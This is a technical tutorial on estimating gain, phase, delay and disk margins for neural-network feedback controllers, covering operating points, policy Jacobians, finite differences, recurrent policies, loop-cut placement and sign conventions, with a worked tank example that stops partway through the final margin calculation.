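# Estimating gain, delay and disk margins of neural-network controllers

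## Feedback loops, learned policies and the idea of a stability margin

A stability margin measures how much a feedback loop can change before it becomes unstable. The change may be in gain (the process responds more strongly or more weakly than its model), in timing (the response arrives late), or in both. Control engineers compute margins before they connect a controller to real equipment because the model behind the design is never quite right. The classical theory applies to linear controllers, whose output is proportional to their input. A neural-network controller is not linear, so to compute a margin for it, engineers have to approximate it first and then check the approximation.

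### Why a stable design can oscillate

In a process plant, the loop has four parts. A sensor measures a level, a temperature or a pressure. The controller compares the measurement with the set point, the value the operators want, and computes a command. A valve carries out the command, and the process responds. The sensor measures that response, which closes the loop. When the controller is a trained neural network, engineers usually call it a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The tank example is about the smallest such loop possible. Its policy is a single neuron. A change at the valve takes one minute to reach the tank, which then responds as a first-order process, meaning that one stored quantity describes its state.

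Delay makes feedback risky. A policy that acts on old measurements keeps opening the valve after the tank has recovered, and is then late to close it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability* explains that the swings grow if the overcorrection is larger than the error before it. They stop growing only when a nonlinearity, such as a valve at its end stop, holds them at a constant size. Engineers call the resulting steady oscillation a limit cycle.

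A loop that behaves well in every simulation can still become unstable on the plant, for ordinary reasons. The model's process gain may be wrong. For example, a replacement valve may pass 50% more flow for the same opening, which makes every correction 50% larger. The model may also leave out a delay in a sampling line or in the control computer. Or the valve may take several seconds to move when the model assumes it moves instantly.

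Errors like these can be almost invisible until someone closes the loop. *Frequency Domain Analysis*, from Åström and Murray's textbook on feedback, compares a first-order process of gain 100 with the same process plus two extra lags, each forty times faster than the main one. The two have nearly the same open-loop step response, but with unit feedback only the first is stable. Actuators and sensor filters add lags of that size. A model's good fit to the plant's open-loop data is therefore weak evidence about how the closed loop will behave, and engineers need a measure that accounts for the whole loop.

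### Frequency response and the critical point

Control engineers find a stability margin from the response to sine waves. When a sine wave is fed into a stable linear system, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, scaled by some factor and shifted in time. The factor is the gain at that frequency, and the shift, expressed as an angle, is the phase. A transfer function describes both in one formula in a complex variable s. Setting s = iω, where ω is the frequency in radians per unit of time, gives a complex number whose length is the gain and whose angle is the phase. An integrator, such as a tank that accumulates its inflow, has the transfer function 1/s, with gain 1/ω and a phase of −90° at every frequency. A pure delay of θ minutes has the transfer function e^(−θs). Its gain is 1 at every frequency and its phase is −ωθ radians, so the same delay causes more phase lag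 at higher frequencies.

If we cut the loop at one place, called the loop break, and send a sine wave in on one side of the cut, the wave passes through the policy, valve, process and sensor and arrives at the other side. The loop transfer function L is the linear response from one side to the other, with the sign set for negative feedback. In a simple loop, L is the product of the components' transfer functions.

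UCSB's *Control System Design Based on Frequency Response Analysis*, a set of textbook slides, uses this cut for a thought experiment. Suppose that at one frequency the wave comes back with its original amplitude but 180° late. The subtraction in the controller inverts it, which puts it in step with the wave that went in. If we then reconnect the loop and remove the outside signal, the returning wave takes that signal's place and the oscillation keeps itself going. In symbols, this condition is L(iω) = −1, and engineers call −1 the critical point. The oscillation grows if the gain is slightly higher and dies away if it is slightly lower.

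That account works for most process loops, but Nyquist's criterion is the exact statement. If L has no unstable behaviour of its own, the closed loop is stable exactly when the curve of L(iω) in the complex plane, plotted over all positive and negative frequencies, makes no net encirclement of −1. *Frequency Domain Analysis* gives an example where the simpler account fails, L = 3(s+6)²/(s(s+1)²). Its curve crosses the negative real axis at −12 and again at −4.5. A wave at the frequency of the first crossing returns in step and twelve times larger, yet the closed loop is stable, and lowering the gain can destabilize it.

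Two more functions describe the closed loop. The sensitivity S = 1/(1+L) is the response of the process output to a disturbance acting on that output, and the complementary sensitivity T = L/(1+L) is its response to the set point. The two add up to 1. Feedback shrinks disturbances at frequencies where |S| is below 1 and magnifies them where |S| is above 1. A controller will typically magnify them at some frequencies, according to 2018 lecture slides from LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund. Since |1+L| is the distance from the curve to the critical point −1, that distance equals 1/|S| at each frequency. Its smallest value is 1/Ms, where Ms is the peak of |S|, so a peak of 2 means that the curve comes within 0.5 of −1.

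### Gain, phase and delay margins

*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) defines the classical margins by multiplying the loop L by a factor f and finding how far f can move from 1 before 1 + fL(iω) = 0 at some frequency. When f is a positive real number, this gives the gain margin. It has an upper limit, the smallest increase that destabilizes the loop, and a lower limit, which is zero for many loops but about 0.22 (1/4.5) for the unusual loop above. Engineers often quote gain margins in decibels, 20 log₁₀ of the factor, so a factor of 2 is about 6 dB. When f is a pure rotation e^(−iφ), this gives the phase margin, the angle that the loop tolerates with its gain unchanged.

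For a loop with one crossing of each kind the formulas are short. Let ω₁₈₀ be the frequency at which the phase of L is −180°, and let ωc, the crossover frequency, be the one at which |L| = 1. Then:

- gain margin = 1 / |L(iω₁₈₀)|
- phase margin = 180° + the phase of L at ωc
- delay margin = phase margin in radians / ωc

An extra delay τ lowers the phase at crossover by ωcτ radians without changing the gain, so the loop reaches −1 when ωcτ equals the phase margin, which gives the delay formula. If there are several crossovers, the delay margin is the smallest of the values the formula gives for them.

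A simple example is an integrator with one minute of delay under proportional control, whose loop transfer function is L = 0.5e^(−s)/s, with time in minutes. The gain is 0.5/ω, so crossover is at 0.5 radians per minute. At that frequency the integrator contributes −90° of phase and the delay −28.6°, leaving a phase margin of 61.4°, or 1.07 radians. Dividing this by the crossover frequency gives a delay margin of 2.14 minutes. The phase reaches −180° at 1.57 radians per minute, where the gain is 0.318, so the gain margin is 3.14. *The SIMC Method for Smooth PID Controller Tuning* (Skogestad and Grimholt, 2012) lists the same values for one class of its recommended settings, with a sensitivity peak of 1.59. The loop would stay stable if the process gain were three times the modelled value, or if the delay were three minutes instead of one. Both changes together would make it unstable, and disk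 margins exist to measure tolerance to combined changes.

The delay margin is worth calculating separately because the gain margin is a poor guide to it. UCSB compares two settings of a PID controller (proportional, integral and derivative action, the standard controller in process plants) on a process with a five-minute time constant and one minute of delay. The gain margins are close, at 1.6 and 1.8, but the phase margins are 40° and 76°, at crossovers of 1.02 and 0.79 radians per minute. Dividing each phase margin, in radians, by its crossover frequency gives delay margins of about 0.7 and 1.7 minutes, so the second setting tolerates more than twice as much extra delay.

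### Customary values

How much margin is enough is largely a matter of convention. In aerospace the usual figures are ±6 dB of gain, meaning that the gain may double or halve, and 45° of phase. For new designs, the Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008) prescribes SAE's *Aerospace* standard for the flight controls of piloted military aircraft, which has a table of gain and phase margin requirements. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, observe that civil aviation rules also use margins. They add that standard training methods give no guarantee about the closed loop, which in their view has limited the use of neural networks in safety-critical work.

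Process engineers accept somewhat lower margins, and they often limit the peak of |S| directly. The strictest limit in the table below comes from *A Ziegler-Nichols Replacement*, a chapter by Åström and Hägglund, who derived PID tuning rules from 134 typical process models.

| Source | Gain margin | Phase margin | Peak of \|S\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seiler and colleagues, typical requirement | ±6 dB (factor of 2) | 45° | none given |
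| UCSB, well-tuned process loop | 1.7 to 4.0 | 30° to 45° | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| Skogestad and Grimholt, typical limits | above 1.7 | above 30° | below 2 |
| *A Ziegler-Nichols Replacement*, design limit | at least 3.5 (implied) | at least 42° (implied) | 1.4 |

The implied entries come from two inequalities: the gain margin is at least Ms/(Ms − 1), and the phase margin is at least 2 arcsin(1/(2Ms)). For example, a peak below 1.7 guarantees a gain margin above 2.43 and a phase margin above 34.2°. Large gain and phase margins do not guarantee a low peak, because a curve can cross the real axis and the unit circle well away from −1 and still pass close to −1 in between.

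A loop with a large gain margin can still have a small phase margin. One loop in Seiler and colleagues' paper has an upper gain margin of 3.6 (about 11 dB), well above 6 dB, but its phase margin of 29.1° is below even the process-control minimum. Some loops also need more than a 45° phase margin. The same paper plots measured responses of many hard disk drives against a simple design model. The model fits up to 2 or 3 radians per second on a normalized scale, and above that the drives depart from it in both gain and phase. A 45° margin might be enough for a slow loop on such a drive, but not for one whose bandwidth extends beyond the range where the model fits.

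All these figures are conventions for linear loops. Saying that a neural-network policy meets them means only that its linear approximation at one operating point does.

### Learned policies and their missing transfer function

Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. The network takes in measurements and outputs an action, the plant or a simulator responds, and a reward function scores the result. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward. Tavakkoli, Sarhadi and Clement trained two controllers this way on a small simulated process, with a reward that penalized tracking error and control effort, for up to 850 episodes of at most 200 steps each. Imitation learning fits the network to recorded pairs of measurements and actions from a human operator or an existing controller in many situations, so it needs no reward. Both methods produce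 a function from measurements to commands, with internal memory if the network is recurrent. Neither a tracking reward nor a fit to recorded actions includes a stability margin unless someone adds one.

A function like this has no transfer function, because only a linear system scales a sine wave by the same factor whatever its amplitude. One example is a single neuron with a tanh activation, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. An input of 0.1 gives an output of 0.0997, a gain of almost 1, while an input of 2 gives 0.964, a gain of 0.48. A large sine wave comes out with flattened peaks, so the output contains frequencies absent from the input. If a small wave is added to a constant input of 2, the neuron scales the wave by only 0.07, the slope of the curve at that point. The neuron's gain depends on how large the signal is and where it is centred, so there is no single L to plot.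 Junnarkar and colleagues handle this by writing the network as a linear system connected to its activation functions, which confines the nonlinearity to a set of simple elements.

The more common approach relies on the fact that, for small enough signals around a fixed point, only the policy's slope matters. Engineers find an operating point, a steady state of plant and policy together, and replace the policy there with its Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of its outputs with respect to its inputs. This gives a linear controller, so they can break the loop, obtain L and compute margins as for any other design. To check the result, they put the original network back and add gain or delay to the nonlinear loop until it no longer settles. If the computed margin and the observed limit disagree, either the calculation contains a mistake or the signals were too large for the linear approximation.

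Tavakkoli and colleagues caution that gain and delay margins, as the formulas define them, may not apply to learned loops, and suggest finding the limits by hand by raising the gain or the delay. They compared their two trained controllers with a classical one designed for the same cost function. The delay margin was 0.85 seconds for the classical controller and 0.55 seconds for the black-box network. The other trained controller, for which the algorithm learned only the gains of a linear feedback law, had a delay margin of 0.08 seconds, less than one 0.1-second step of the simulation. It still brought the process to its set point with no steady-state error.

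## Finding the operating point and linearizing the policy

Engineers first find the point where the closed loop comes to rest. They then fix the policy in its deployed form, differentiate it at that point, and check that the linearized loop is stable, because an unstable loop has no margins.

### Solving for the steady state

The process in the tank example has the transfer function 2e^(−s)/(10s + 1), with time in minutes. After a one-minute delay, the level moves towards a new value with a time constant of 10 minutes, and its final change is twice the change at the valve. The policy is u = tanh(z) with z = 10(e + I/10), where e is the set point minus the level and I is the integral of e over time. Both u and the level are deviations from a normal condition. The tanh keeps u between −1 and 1, and without it the policy would be an ordinary proportional-integral (PI) controller.

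At steady state the integral I is constant, which requires e = 0. The level then equals the set point r, and because the level is 2u, the command u must be r/2. A set point of 0 gives u = 0 and I = 0. A set point of 1.6 gives u = 0.8 and I = 1.10, since tanh(1.10) ≈ 0.8. A set point of 2 or more would require u to be at least 1, which the tanh never reaches, so there is no operating point and the integral grows without bound.

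Many trained policies have no integral input, and these usually settle away from the set point. Suppose the tank policy is u = tanh(10e). With a set point of 1.6, the steady state satisfies e + 2 tanh(10e) = 1.6, which gives e = 0.098 and u = 0.75. The policy's slope there is 4.4. Linearizing at the set point, where e = 0, would give a slope of 10, more than twice the true value, and every margin calculated from it would be wrong.

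For larger systems the equation has the same form. If the plant's state x obeys dx/dt = f(x, u) and the policy is u = π(x), the operating point x̄ solves f(x̄, π(x̄)) = 0. A root-finding routine such as Newton's method starts from a guess, usually the set point, linearizes the equation there, solves the linear version for a better guess, and repeats. Running a simulation until the state stops changing is easier, but it finds only stable steady states. A root-finder can also find the unstable ones, which an engineer most needs to know about.

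In *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021) used root-finding in this way and noted that the equilibrium under a neural network generally differs from the goal state. In a follow-up on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft, *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022), they found that plain networks often had equilibria far from the target. Even when such an equilibrium was stable, the aircraft would fly steadily at the wrong altitude, course or attitude.

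The training data can cause part of the problem. Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, trained networks to imitate optimal manoeuvres that all end at the same target state. That state therefore appears once per manoeuvre, each time with a different action that depends on where the manoeuvre began. A network fitted to these contradictory examples will mostly output something near their average, which is not necessarily the action that holds the vehicle still. Izzo et al. therefore replaced the action at the target with the equilibrium action before training.

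### Fixing the policy in its deployed form

Policies often behave differently in training and in use. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained a network to balance a pendulum on a cart. Its inputs are the cart's position and velocity and the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. It has two hidden layers of 36 and 10 neurons, and it outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. During training, the algorithm explored by sampling the motor voltage from that distribution and clipping it to ±10 volts. On the real pendulum, Xu and Tran applied the mean instead of sampling. The function to linearize is therefore the deterministic one from the four measurements to the mean voltage.

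The linearization also has to use the input normalization values stored with the deployed policy. Many training programs subtract a running mean from each input and divide by a running standard deviation, and both keep changing during training. If an input's standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the same weights give a policy twice as steep in that input.

Anything else that acts on the command before it reaches the actuator also belongs to the policy. In Xu and Tran's controller, the network's output is the voltage divided by 10, so the Jacobian of the network alone would understate the loop gain tenfold. A rate limiter has a slope of 1 at a steady operating point, because a sine wave of amplitude a and frequency ω never changes faster than aω, and a small enough wave therefore passes through unchanged. If the network outputs an increment that the control software adds to the previous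 command, the software acts as an integrator, and the linear model has to include it.

### The Jacobian, layer by layer

Izzo and colleagues write the whole chain as a sequence of steps. A function g_pre rescales the measurements. Each layer i multiplies its input by a weight matrix Wᵢ, adds a bias vector bᵢ and applies an activation function σᵢ to every element. A function g_post converts the last layer's output into physical units. By the chain rule, the Jacobian is the product of the slopes of these steps, with the last step on the left:

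J = G_post · Dₗ Wₗ · … · D₁ W₁ · D₀ W₀ · G_pre

Here G_pre and G_post are the slopes of the two scaling functions, and l is the index of the last layer. Each Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of that layer's activation functions at the operating point. The biases do not appear in the product, but they affect the entries of Dᵢ because they help determine the input to each activation function.

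The tank policy has one layer and no scaling. The weights are 10 for e and 1 for I, and the slope of tanh(z) is 1 − tanh²(z), or 1 − u². At u = 0 this slope is 1, so the policy's slopes in (e, I) are (10, 1). At u = 0.8 it is 0.36, so they are (3.6, 0.36). The controllers at the two operating points have the same ratio of proportional to integral action, but their gains differ by a factor of 2.8.

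Hardware tests provide some evidence that such a Jacobian can stand in for the network. *Very High Frequency Interpolation for Direct Torque Control* (2025) describes a robot whose policy computes torque commands 200 times a second. Between evaluations, the robot ran linear feedback at 40,000 updates a second, using the Jacobian of the policy's output with respect to the robot's state. The policy worked on the robot with this feedback, but high-frequency vibration made it unusable otherwise. Since the network is re-evaluated every 5 milliseconds, the experiment supports the linear model over very short intervals, but a margin calculation relies on the model for as long as the loop stays near its operating point.

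### Automatic differentiation and finite differences

Automatic differentiation breaks a program into elementary operations whose derivatives are known and combines those derivatives by the chain rule as it runs. Every deep-learning framework includes it, because training needs derivatives. A finite difference requires only the ability to run the policy. The central version runs the policy once with one input raised by a small step h and once with that input lowered by h, then divides the difference between the two outputs by 2h.

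The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains why the finite-difference step is hard to choose. If the step is large, the function's curvature distorts the estimate (truncation error), but if it is small, the two outputs agree in nearly all their digits and subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error. Automatic differentiation avoids this problem because it doesn't use a step.

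The tank policy shows both errors. A step of 0.1 in e gives a slope of 7.6 at u = 0, where the true value is 10, and 4.4 at u = 0.8, where it is 3.6. The first estimate is over 20% too low and the second over 20% too high. A step of 10⁻⁸ at u = 0.8 changes the output by about 7 × 10⁻⁸, but single-precision numbers near 0.8 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding largely determines the estimate.

For a central difference, the total error is roughly h²|π‴|/6 + ε|π|/h, where π‴ is the third derivative and ε is the machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next number the computer can represent. The error is smallest at h = (3ε|π|/|π‴|)^(1/3). *Derivative Computation in PINNs* (2026) gives the best step for a derivative of order k as proportional to ε^(1/(k+2)), which is the cube root of ε for a first derivative. The cube root is about 6 × 10⁻⁶ in double precision and 0.005 in single precision. The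 steep tank neuron needs a smaller step, about 0.0008 in single precision at u = 0.8. For a 16-bit number format with ε near 0.001, the cube root is 0.1, which is too large a step for a neuron this steep. It is safest to evaluate the policy in double precision, try steps over several orders of magnitude, and look for a range where the estimate stops changing.

Finite differences are practical for computing a policy Jacobian, which only needs derivatives with respect to the measurements. They need extra function evaluations for every input, but four measurements take only eight evaluations. Training needs derivatives with respect to millions of weights, which rules them out there. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) lists two main uses for finite differences, which are differentiating functions with few inputs whose code is not accessible and testing derivative code. Both uses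 apply here. The code of a policy compiled into a plant's control computer may be inaccessible. Even when automatic differentiation is available, a finite difference taken through the complete deployed program will reveal a scaling factor that the engineer forgot to include.

Xu and Tran used another method, the complex step, to calculate how the pendulum's motion depends on the parameters of its model. This method adds a tiny imaginary amount ih to the input and divides the imaginary part of the output by h. It involves no subtraction, so h can be extremely small. Without a controller, the results matched automatic differentiation to within a relative mean square error of 10⁻⁵. The method was also up to five times faster. The errors were much larger with the neural network in the loop, because the method requires a smooth function and the network's ReLU neurons have a kink.

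### Policies with memory

The Jacobian of the present action with respect to the present inputs fully describes the linearized policy only if the policy has no memory. Many policies have memory, partly because a single measurement seldom reveals the whole state of a plant. A level reading, for example, does not show whether the level is rising or falling. Designers therefore also give the policy its last few measurements, or use a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one step to the next.

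In both cases the linearized policy is a small dynamic system of its own. With ξ for its memory, y for the measurement, k for the time step, and all quantities taken as deviations from the operating point, it has the state-space form:

- ξ(k+1) = A ξ(k) + B y(k)
- u(k) = C ξ(k) + D y(k)

The linearized policy's transfer function is K(z) = C(zI − A)⁻¹B + D, where I is the identity matrix and z = e^(iωT) for a frequency ω and a sampling interval T.

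For a policy that sees the present measurement and the previous one, with slopes J₀ and J₁, the memory is the previous measurement. Then A = 0, B = 1, C = J₁ and D = J₀, and the transfer function is J₀ + J₁z⁻¹. With more past measurements, A becomes a matrix that shifts each one down a place at every step. Suppose J₀ = 6 and J₁ = −5. A lasting change of 1 in the measurement changes the action by 6 − 5 = 1. A measurement that flips between +1 and −1 at every step makes the action swing between +11 and −11. Adding the slopes and treating the policy as a fixed gain of 1 is therefore accurate for slow signals but too low by a factor of 11 for the fastest ones.

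Recurrent networks need one more step of algebra. Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*, write such a policy as a linear system connected to its activation functions φ:

- ξ(k+1) = A_K ξ + B_K1 w + B_K2 y
- u = C_K1 ξ + D_K1 w + D_K2 y
- v = C_K2 ξ + D_K3 w + D_K4 y, with w = φ(v)

Here v collects the inputs of the neurons and w their outputs. For small deviations, w = Σv, where Σ is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes at the operating point. Substituting this into the third line and solving for w gives w = M(C_K2 ξ + D_K4 y), with M = Σ(I − D_K3 Σ)⁻¹. The first two lines then become:

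- A = A_K + B_K1 M C_K2
- B = B_K2 + B_K1 M D_K4
- C = C_K1 + D_K1 M C_K2
- D = D_K2 + D_K1 M D_K4

In an ordinary recurrent network, D_K3 is zero, so M = Σ. For any architecture, automatic differentiation can also give A, B, C and D directly. One step of the policy maps (hidden state, measurement) to (next hidden state, action), and A, B, C and D are the four blocks of that function's Jacobian. The hidden state must be at its steady value, which the root-finder can solve for along with the plant's state. Most programs initialize the hidden state to zero, and leaving it there evaluates the slopes of the activation functions at the wrong point.

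Static slopes do not show the phase lag that a policy's memory adds. Consider a one-neuron policy with ξ(k+1) = tanh(0.9ξ + 0.1y) and u = 5ξ. Linearizing at the equilibrium ξ = y = 0 gives A = 0.9, B = 0.1, C = 5 and D = 0. The slope from measurement to action is 0 within the same step and 5 after the memory settles. At a frequency of 0.1 radians per step, the gain is 3.6 and the action lags the measurement by 46°, which would use up a 45° phase margin.

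The tank policy also has memory, in its integral state I. In continuous time, dI/dt = e, so A = 0 and B = 1. At u = 0, the slopes give C = 1 and D = 10, so the linearized policy is 10 + 1/s. At u = 0.8, it is 3.6 + 0.36/s.

### Kinks and saturated outputs

The ReLU, max(0, x), is the most common activation function, and its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. A ReLU policy therefore consists of flat pieces joined along edges. Inside a piece the policy is linear apart from a constant, so the linearization is exact until a signal crosses an edge. On an edge the slope depends on the direction of movement, so there is no single Jacobian.

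Differentiation software returns a slope even at a kink, where the policy has no derivative. Consider a policy with two neurons, u = 2 max(0, e) − 6 max(0, −e), whose slope is 2 for positive errors and 6 for negative ones. Common frameworks assign the ReLU a slope of 0 at its kink, so automatic differentiation returns 0 at e = 0. A central difference returns 4, and the policy doesn't have either slope at any error. This problem can easily arise in a ReLU network without bias terms, because every neuron has its kink at zero input, which is often where the set point lies.

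A simple test for this problem is to compute the distance from the operating point to each hidden neuron's edge, which is the magnitude of the neuron's input v divided by the length of the gradient of v with respect to the measurements. If the shortest distance is well above the measurement noise, the Jacobian is reliable. If it is below the noise, it is better to compute the slopes on both sides of the edge and a set of margins for each. Having good margins on both sides does not guarantee stability, since a system that switches between two stable linear systems can be unstable. Larger motions cross more edges, and the later discussion of where local margins mislead covers that case.

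Designers can avoid kinks by choosing smooth activation functions. Izzo and colleagues used softplus, log(1 + eˣ), which is a rounded version of the ReLU, with tanh at the output. They report that it trained about as well as ReLU on their quadcopter. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues note that smooth activations make the closed-loop Jacobian exact, which also makes it easier to solve for the equilibrium.

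Saturation causes the opposite problem, a slope that exists but is close to zero. If the software clips the command and the operating point lies beyond the limit, small changes in the measurements have no effect on the action, and the plant runs without feedback. For a stable plant, the formulas then give infinite margins, but only because nothing is being controlled. With a tanh output, the slopes shrink gradually as the action approaches its limit. At u = 0.99, the tank policy's slopes are down to (0.2, 0.02). An operating point this close to a limit usually indicates an undersized actuator or an unrealistic set point, which a better linearization will not fix.

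Designers can partly choose where the output limit sits relative to the operating point. In their aircraft paper, Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues replaced the hard clip at the output with a smooth S-shaped curve, scaled to have a slope of exactly 1 at the equilibrium command, so the limit doesn't change the policy's local gain. The smooth curve also helps training, which stalls when the output is clipped and its gradient is zero.

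### Checking local stability

For a policy without memory and with Jacobian J, deviations near the operating point obey dx/dt = (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u · J)x. The loop is locally stable if every eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets has a negative real part. The real part sets how fast a deviation decays, and the imaginary part sets how fast it oscillates. Izzo and colleagues keep the plant term, ∂f/∂x, separate from the network's feedback term, ∂f/∂u · J, which is useful later because extra gain or delay in the policy changes only the feedback term. For a policy with memory, the matrix also includes the rows for ξ.

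A finite matrix cannot represent a pure delay exactly, so for the tank we look for solutions of the form e^(st). These must satisfy (10s + 1)(s + k e^(−s)) = 0, where k is 2 at u = 0 and 0.72 at u = 0.8. The first bracket always gives a decaying solution. The second gives only decaying solutions if k is below π/2, or about 1.57. At u = 0.8, the slowest of these to decay is an oscillation with a time constant of 1.8 minutes. At the set point where u = 0, the loop is unstable with the same policy weights. A small disturbance starts an oscillation with a period of 3.75 minutes that nearly doubles with each cycle until the tanh flattens and limits it.

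Trained networks often fail this test. In their 2021 study, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang trained networks to stabilize a version of Burgers' equation, a fluid dynamics model. The system has 64 states and 2 control inputs and is unstable without control. They solved for optimal trajectories and trained networks on 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 of them, ten times for each size, with new data and initial weights each time. They then found an equilibrium near the goal for each network and computed the eigenvalues there. Plain networks were locally stable only once they reached high test accuracy, which took large training sets and long training. Networks with a built-in classical linear controller, discussed further in the section on training, were locally stable even with little data.

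*A Deep Learning Framework for Optimal Feedback Control of High-Dimensional Nonlinear Systems* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, 2022), the dissertation that grew out of this work, reports no clean accuracy threshold for local stability, which varied widely from network to network until accuracy was high. Two plain networks, each trained on 64 trajectories, had average errors of 2.4% and 1.7% of the largest optimal command. In simulation from the same starting state, the first followed the optimal path for a while, then suddenly went unstable and settled in the wrong place. The second stabilized the system at a cost 0.75% above the optimum, compared with 21.7% for a standard linear controller.

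This is probably because test accuracy measures the policy's output, while local stability depends on its slope. Adding a ripple of height 0.01 and wavelength 0.1 to an ideal policy hardly affects the average error, but it changes the slope by up to 2π × 0.01/0.1, or 0.63. A theorem in the 2021 paper is consistent with this. It shows that if the largest error in the command is small enough, trajectories that start near the goal end up within a distance of it proportional to that error, but it does not show that they converge to the goal. Even some of the networks in the dissertation that passed the eigenvalue test failed to stabilize the full nonlinear system from starting states at the edge of the training region.

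## Breaking the loop and computing gain and delay margins

After the linearized loop passes the stability test, the engineer chooses where to cut it and computes the response from one side of the cut to the other. The margins measure how much extra gain or delay the loop can tolerate at the cut, so the cut's location determines which faults they cover.

### Where to cut

Two kinds of cut correspond to real hardware. A cut at the actuator command, between the policy and the valve, shows how much error the loop tolerates in the valve's size, the actuator's speed and the policy's computing time. A cut at a measurement shows how much error it tolerates in one sensor, including its calibration, its filter and any delay before the signal reaches the policy. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) uses the second kind, defining the delay margin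 of a learned policy as the largest measurement delay at which the loop stays stable.

Flying robots have delays in both their commands and their measurements. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) describes a simulator with separate delays on commands, joint measurements and the velocities from the state estimator. *E2E-Fly* (2026), which presents a system for training and deploying quadrotor policies, reports that communication latency missing from the simulator often caused high-frequency oscillation on the real vehicle, and sometimes complete loss of control.

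The tank has one command and one measurement. Cutting the loop at the valve or at the level signal gives the same L, because the wave passes through the same elements in a different order. Cutting inside the policy gives a different L, because the neuron receives both the error e and its integral I. At u = 0.8, the gain margin is 8.4 when only the wire carrying I is cut, 2.23 when only the wire carrying e is cut, and 2.18 when the cut is at the valve. The valve figure is the one to use, since an oversized valve or a miscalibrated level sensor changes both paths at once. For the same reason, if a policy receives its last few measurements, the cut belongs before the buffer that stores them.

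Engineers make the cut in the linear model and leave the nonlinear simulation connected. *Compute Open-Loop Response*, from Simulink's maker, MathWorks, warns that removing the feedback wire from a nonlinear model changes its operating point and therefore its linearization. In the tank, disconnecting the level signal would leave the policy with a constant error. The integral would grow, the tanh would saturate, and the slope would fall towards zero. Simulink's loop-opening marker avoids this by removing the feedback from the linear model while keeping the signal values of the closed loop.

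### Why the answer depends on the cut

Suppose that a policy has one action and several measurements. Let Jᵢ be the slope of the action with respect to measurement i, and Gᵢ(s) the plant's response from the action to that measurement. Then:

- cut at the action: L = −(J₁G₁ + J₂G₂ + …)
- cut at measurement 1: L₁ = −J₁G₁ / (1 − J₂G₂ − …)

The second formula has a denominator because the other measurements stay connected and go on shaping the plant's behaviour during the test.

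A cart of unit mass shows how much this can matter. Its policy, linearized at rest, applies the force u = −(x + 2v), where x is the position and v the velocity. Any positive gain factor leaves the loop stable at all three possible cuts, so the gain margins are identical. The delay margins are not:

| Cut | Loop transfer function | Crossover (rad/s) | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force command | (2s + 1)/s² | 2.06 | 0.65 s |
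| Velocity measurement | 2s/(s² + 1) | 0.41 and 2.41 | 0.65 s |
| Position measurement | 1/(s(s + 2)) | 0.49 | 2.74 s |

The cart can tolerate four times as much delay in the position signal as in the velocity signal. An engineer who tested only the position signal would therefore badly overestimate how much computing delay the cart can tolerate.

If the controller also has several actions, L becomes a matrix, and the order of multiplication matters. MathWorks defines L as the controller times the plant when the loop is cut at the plant's inputs, and as the plant times the controller when it is cut at the plant's outputs. The usual practice is to cut one channel at a time and leave the rest connected, which gives one set of margins per channel.

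That practice can miss a serious weakness. In an example from Seiler and colleagues, a simplified spinning satellite has two inputs and two outputs, and a cut at any one of the four gives an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of 90°. Yet multiplying one input by 0.9 and the other by 1.1 makes the satellite unstable. The closed-loop polynomial shows why. With factors f₁ and f₂ on the two inputs, it is

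s² + (f₁ + f₂)s + f₁f₂ + 100(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

The last term is zero whenever either factor equals 1, so it is always zero when only one channel changes. With factors of 0.9 and 1.1 it is −1, and adding this to the 0.99 before it makes the constant term negative. Multi-loop margins cover changes in several channels at once.

Sometimes the other loops should be open when one loop's margins are computed. In a cascade, the outer loop's level controller sets the target for the inner loop's flow controller, and operators may switch the outer controller to manual. MathWorks' *getLoopTransfer* documents a function that cuts the inner loop with the outer one open, which gives the inner loop's margins when the outer controller is in manual.

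### The sign of L

The formulas for gain and phase margins assume negative feedback, but software often returns L for positive feedback. This happens because a program that injects a signal at the cut and records what comes back has already included the feedback's minus sign. For a plant G and a controller C, MathWorks notes that the function that computes L returns −CG by default, while the command that computes margins requires CG. Seiler and colleagues give the same warning about Simulink's linearization command. Users can correct the sign by passing −L to the margin routine or by requesting the negative-feedback version of L.

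Neural-network policies add another way to make this mistake. If a policy takes the error r − y, automatic differentiation with respect to the measurement y returns a slope that already includes the minus sign from the subtraction. For the tank at u = 0.8, the slope with respect to the level is −3.6, and multiplying it by the plant's response gives the positive-feedback version.

With the wrong sign, the formulas give the tank a gain margin of 6.5 and a delay margin of 5.5 minutes. Both look plausible but are about three and five times the true values, respectively. The loop with the wrong sign is unstable, so a program that also tests closed-loop stability will catch the error. The phase at low frequency also reveals it. With an integrator and a stable plant of positive gain, the phase of L should start near −90°. If it starts near +90°, the sign is wrong.

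### The tank's margins at u = 0.8

The linearized policy and the process are

K(s) = 3.6 + 0.36/s = 0.36(10s + 1)/s

P(s) = 2e^(−s)/(10s + 1)

The factor 10s + 1 cancels in their product, which leaves

L(s) = 0.72e^(−s)/s

At frequency ω the gain is 0.72/ω. The phase is −90° from the integrator and −ω radians from the delay.

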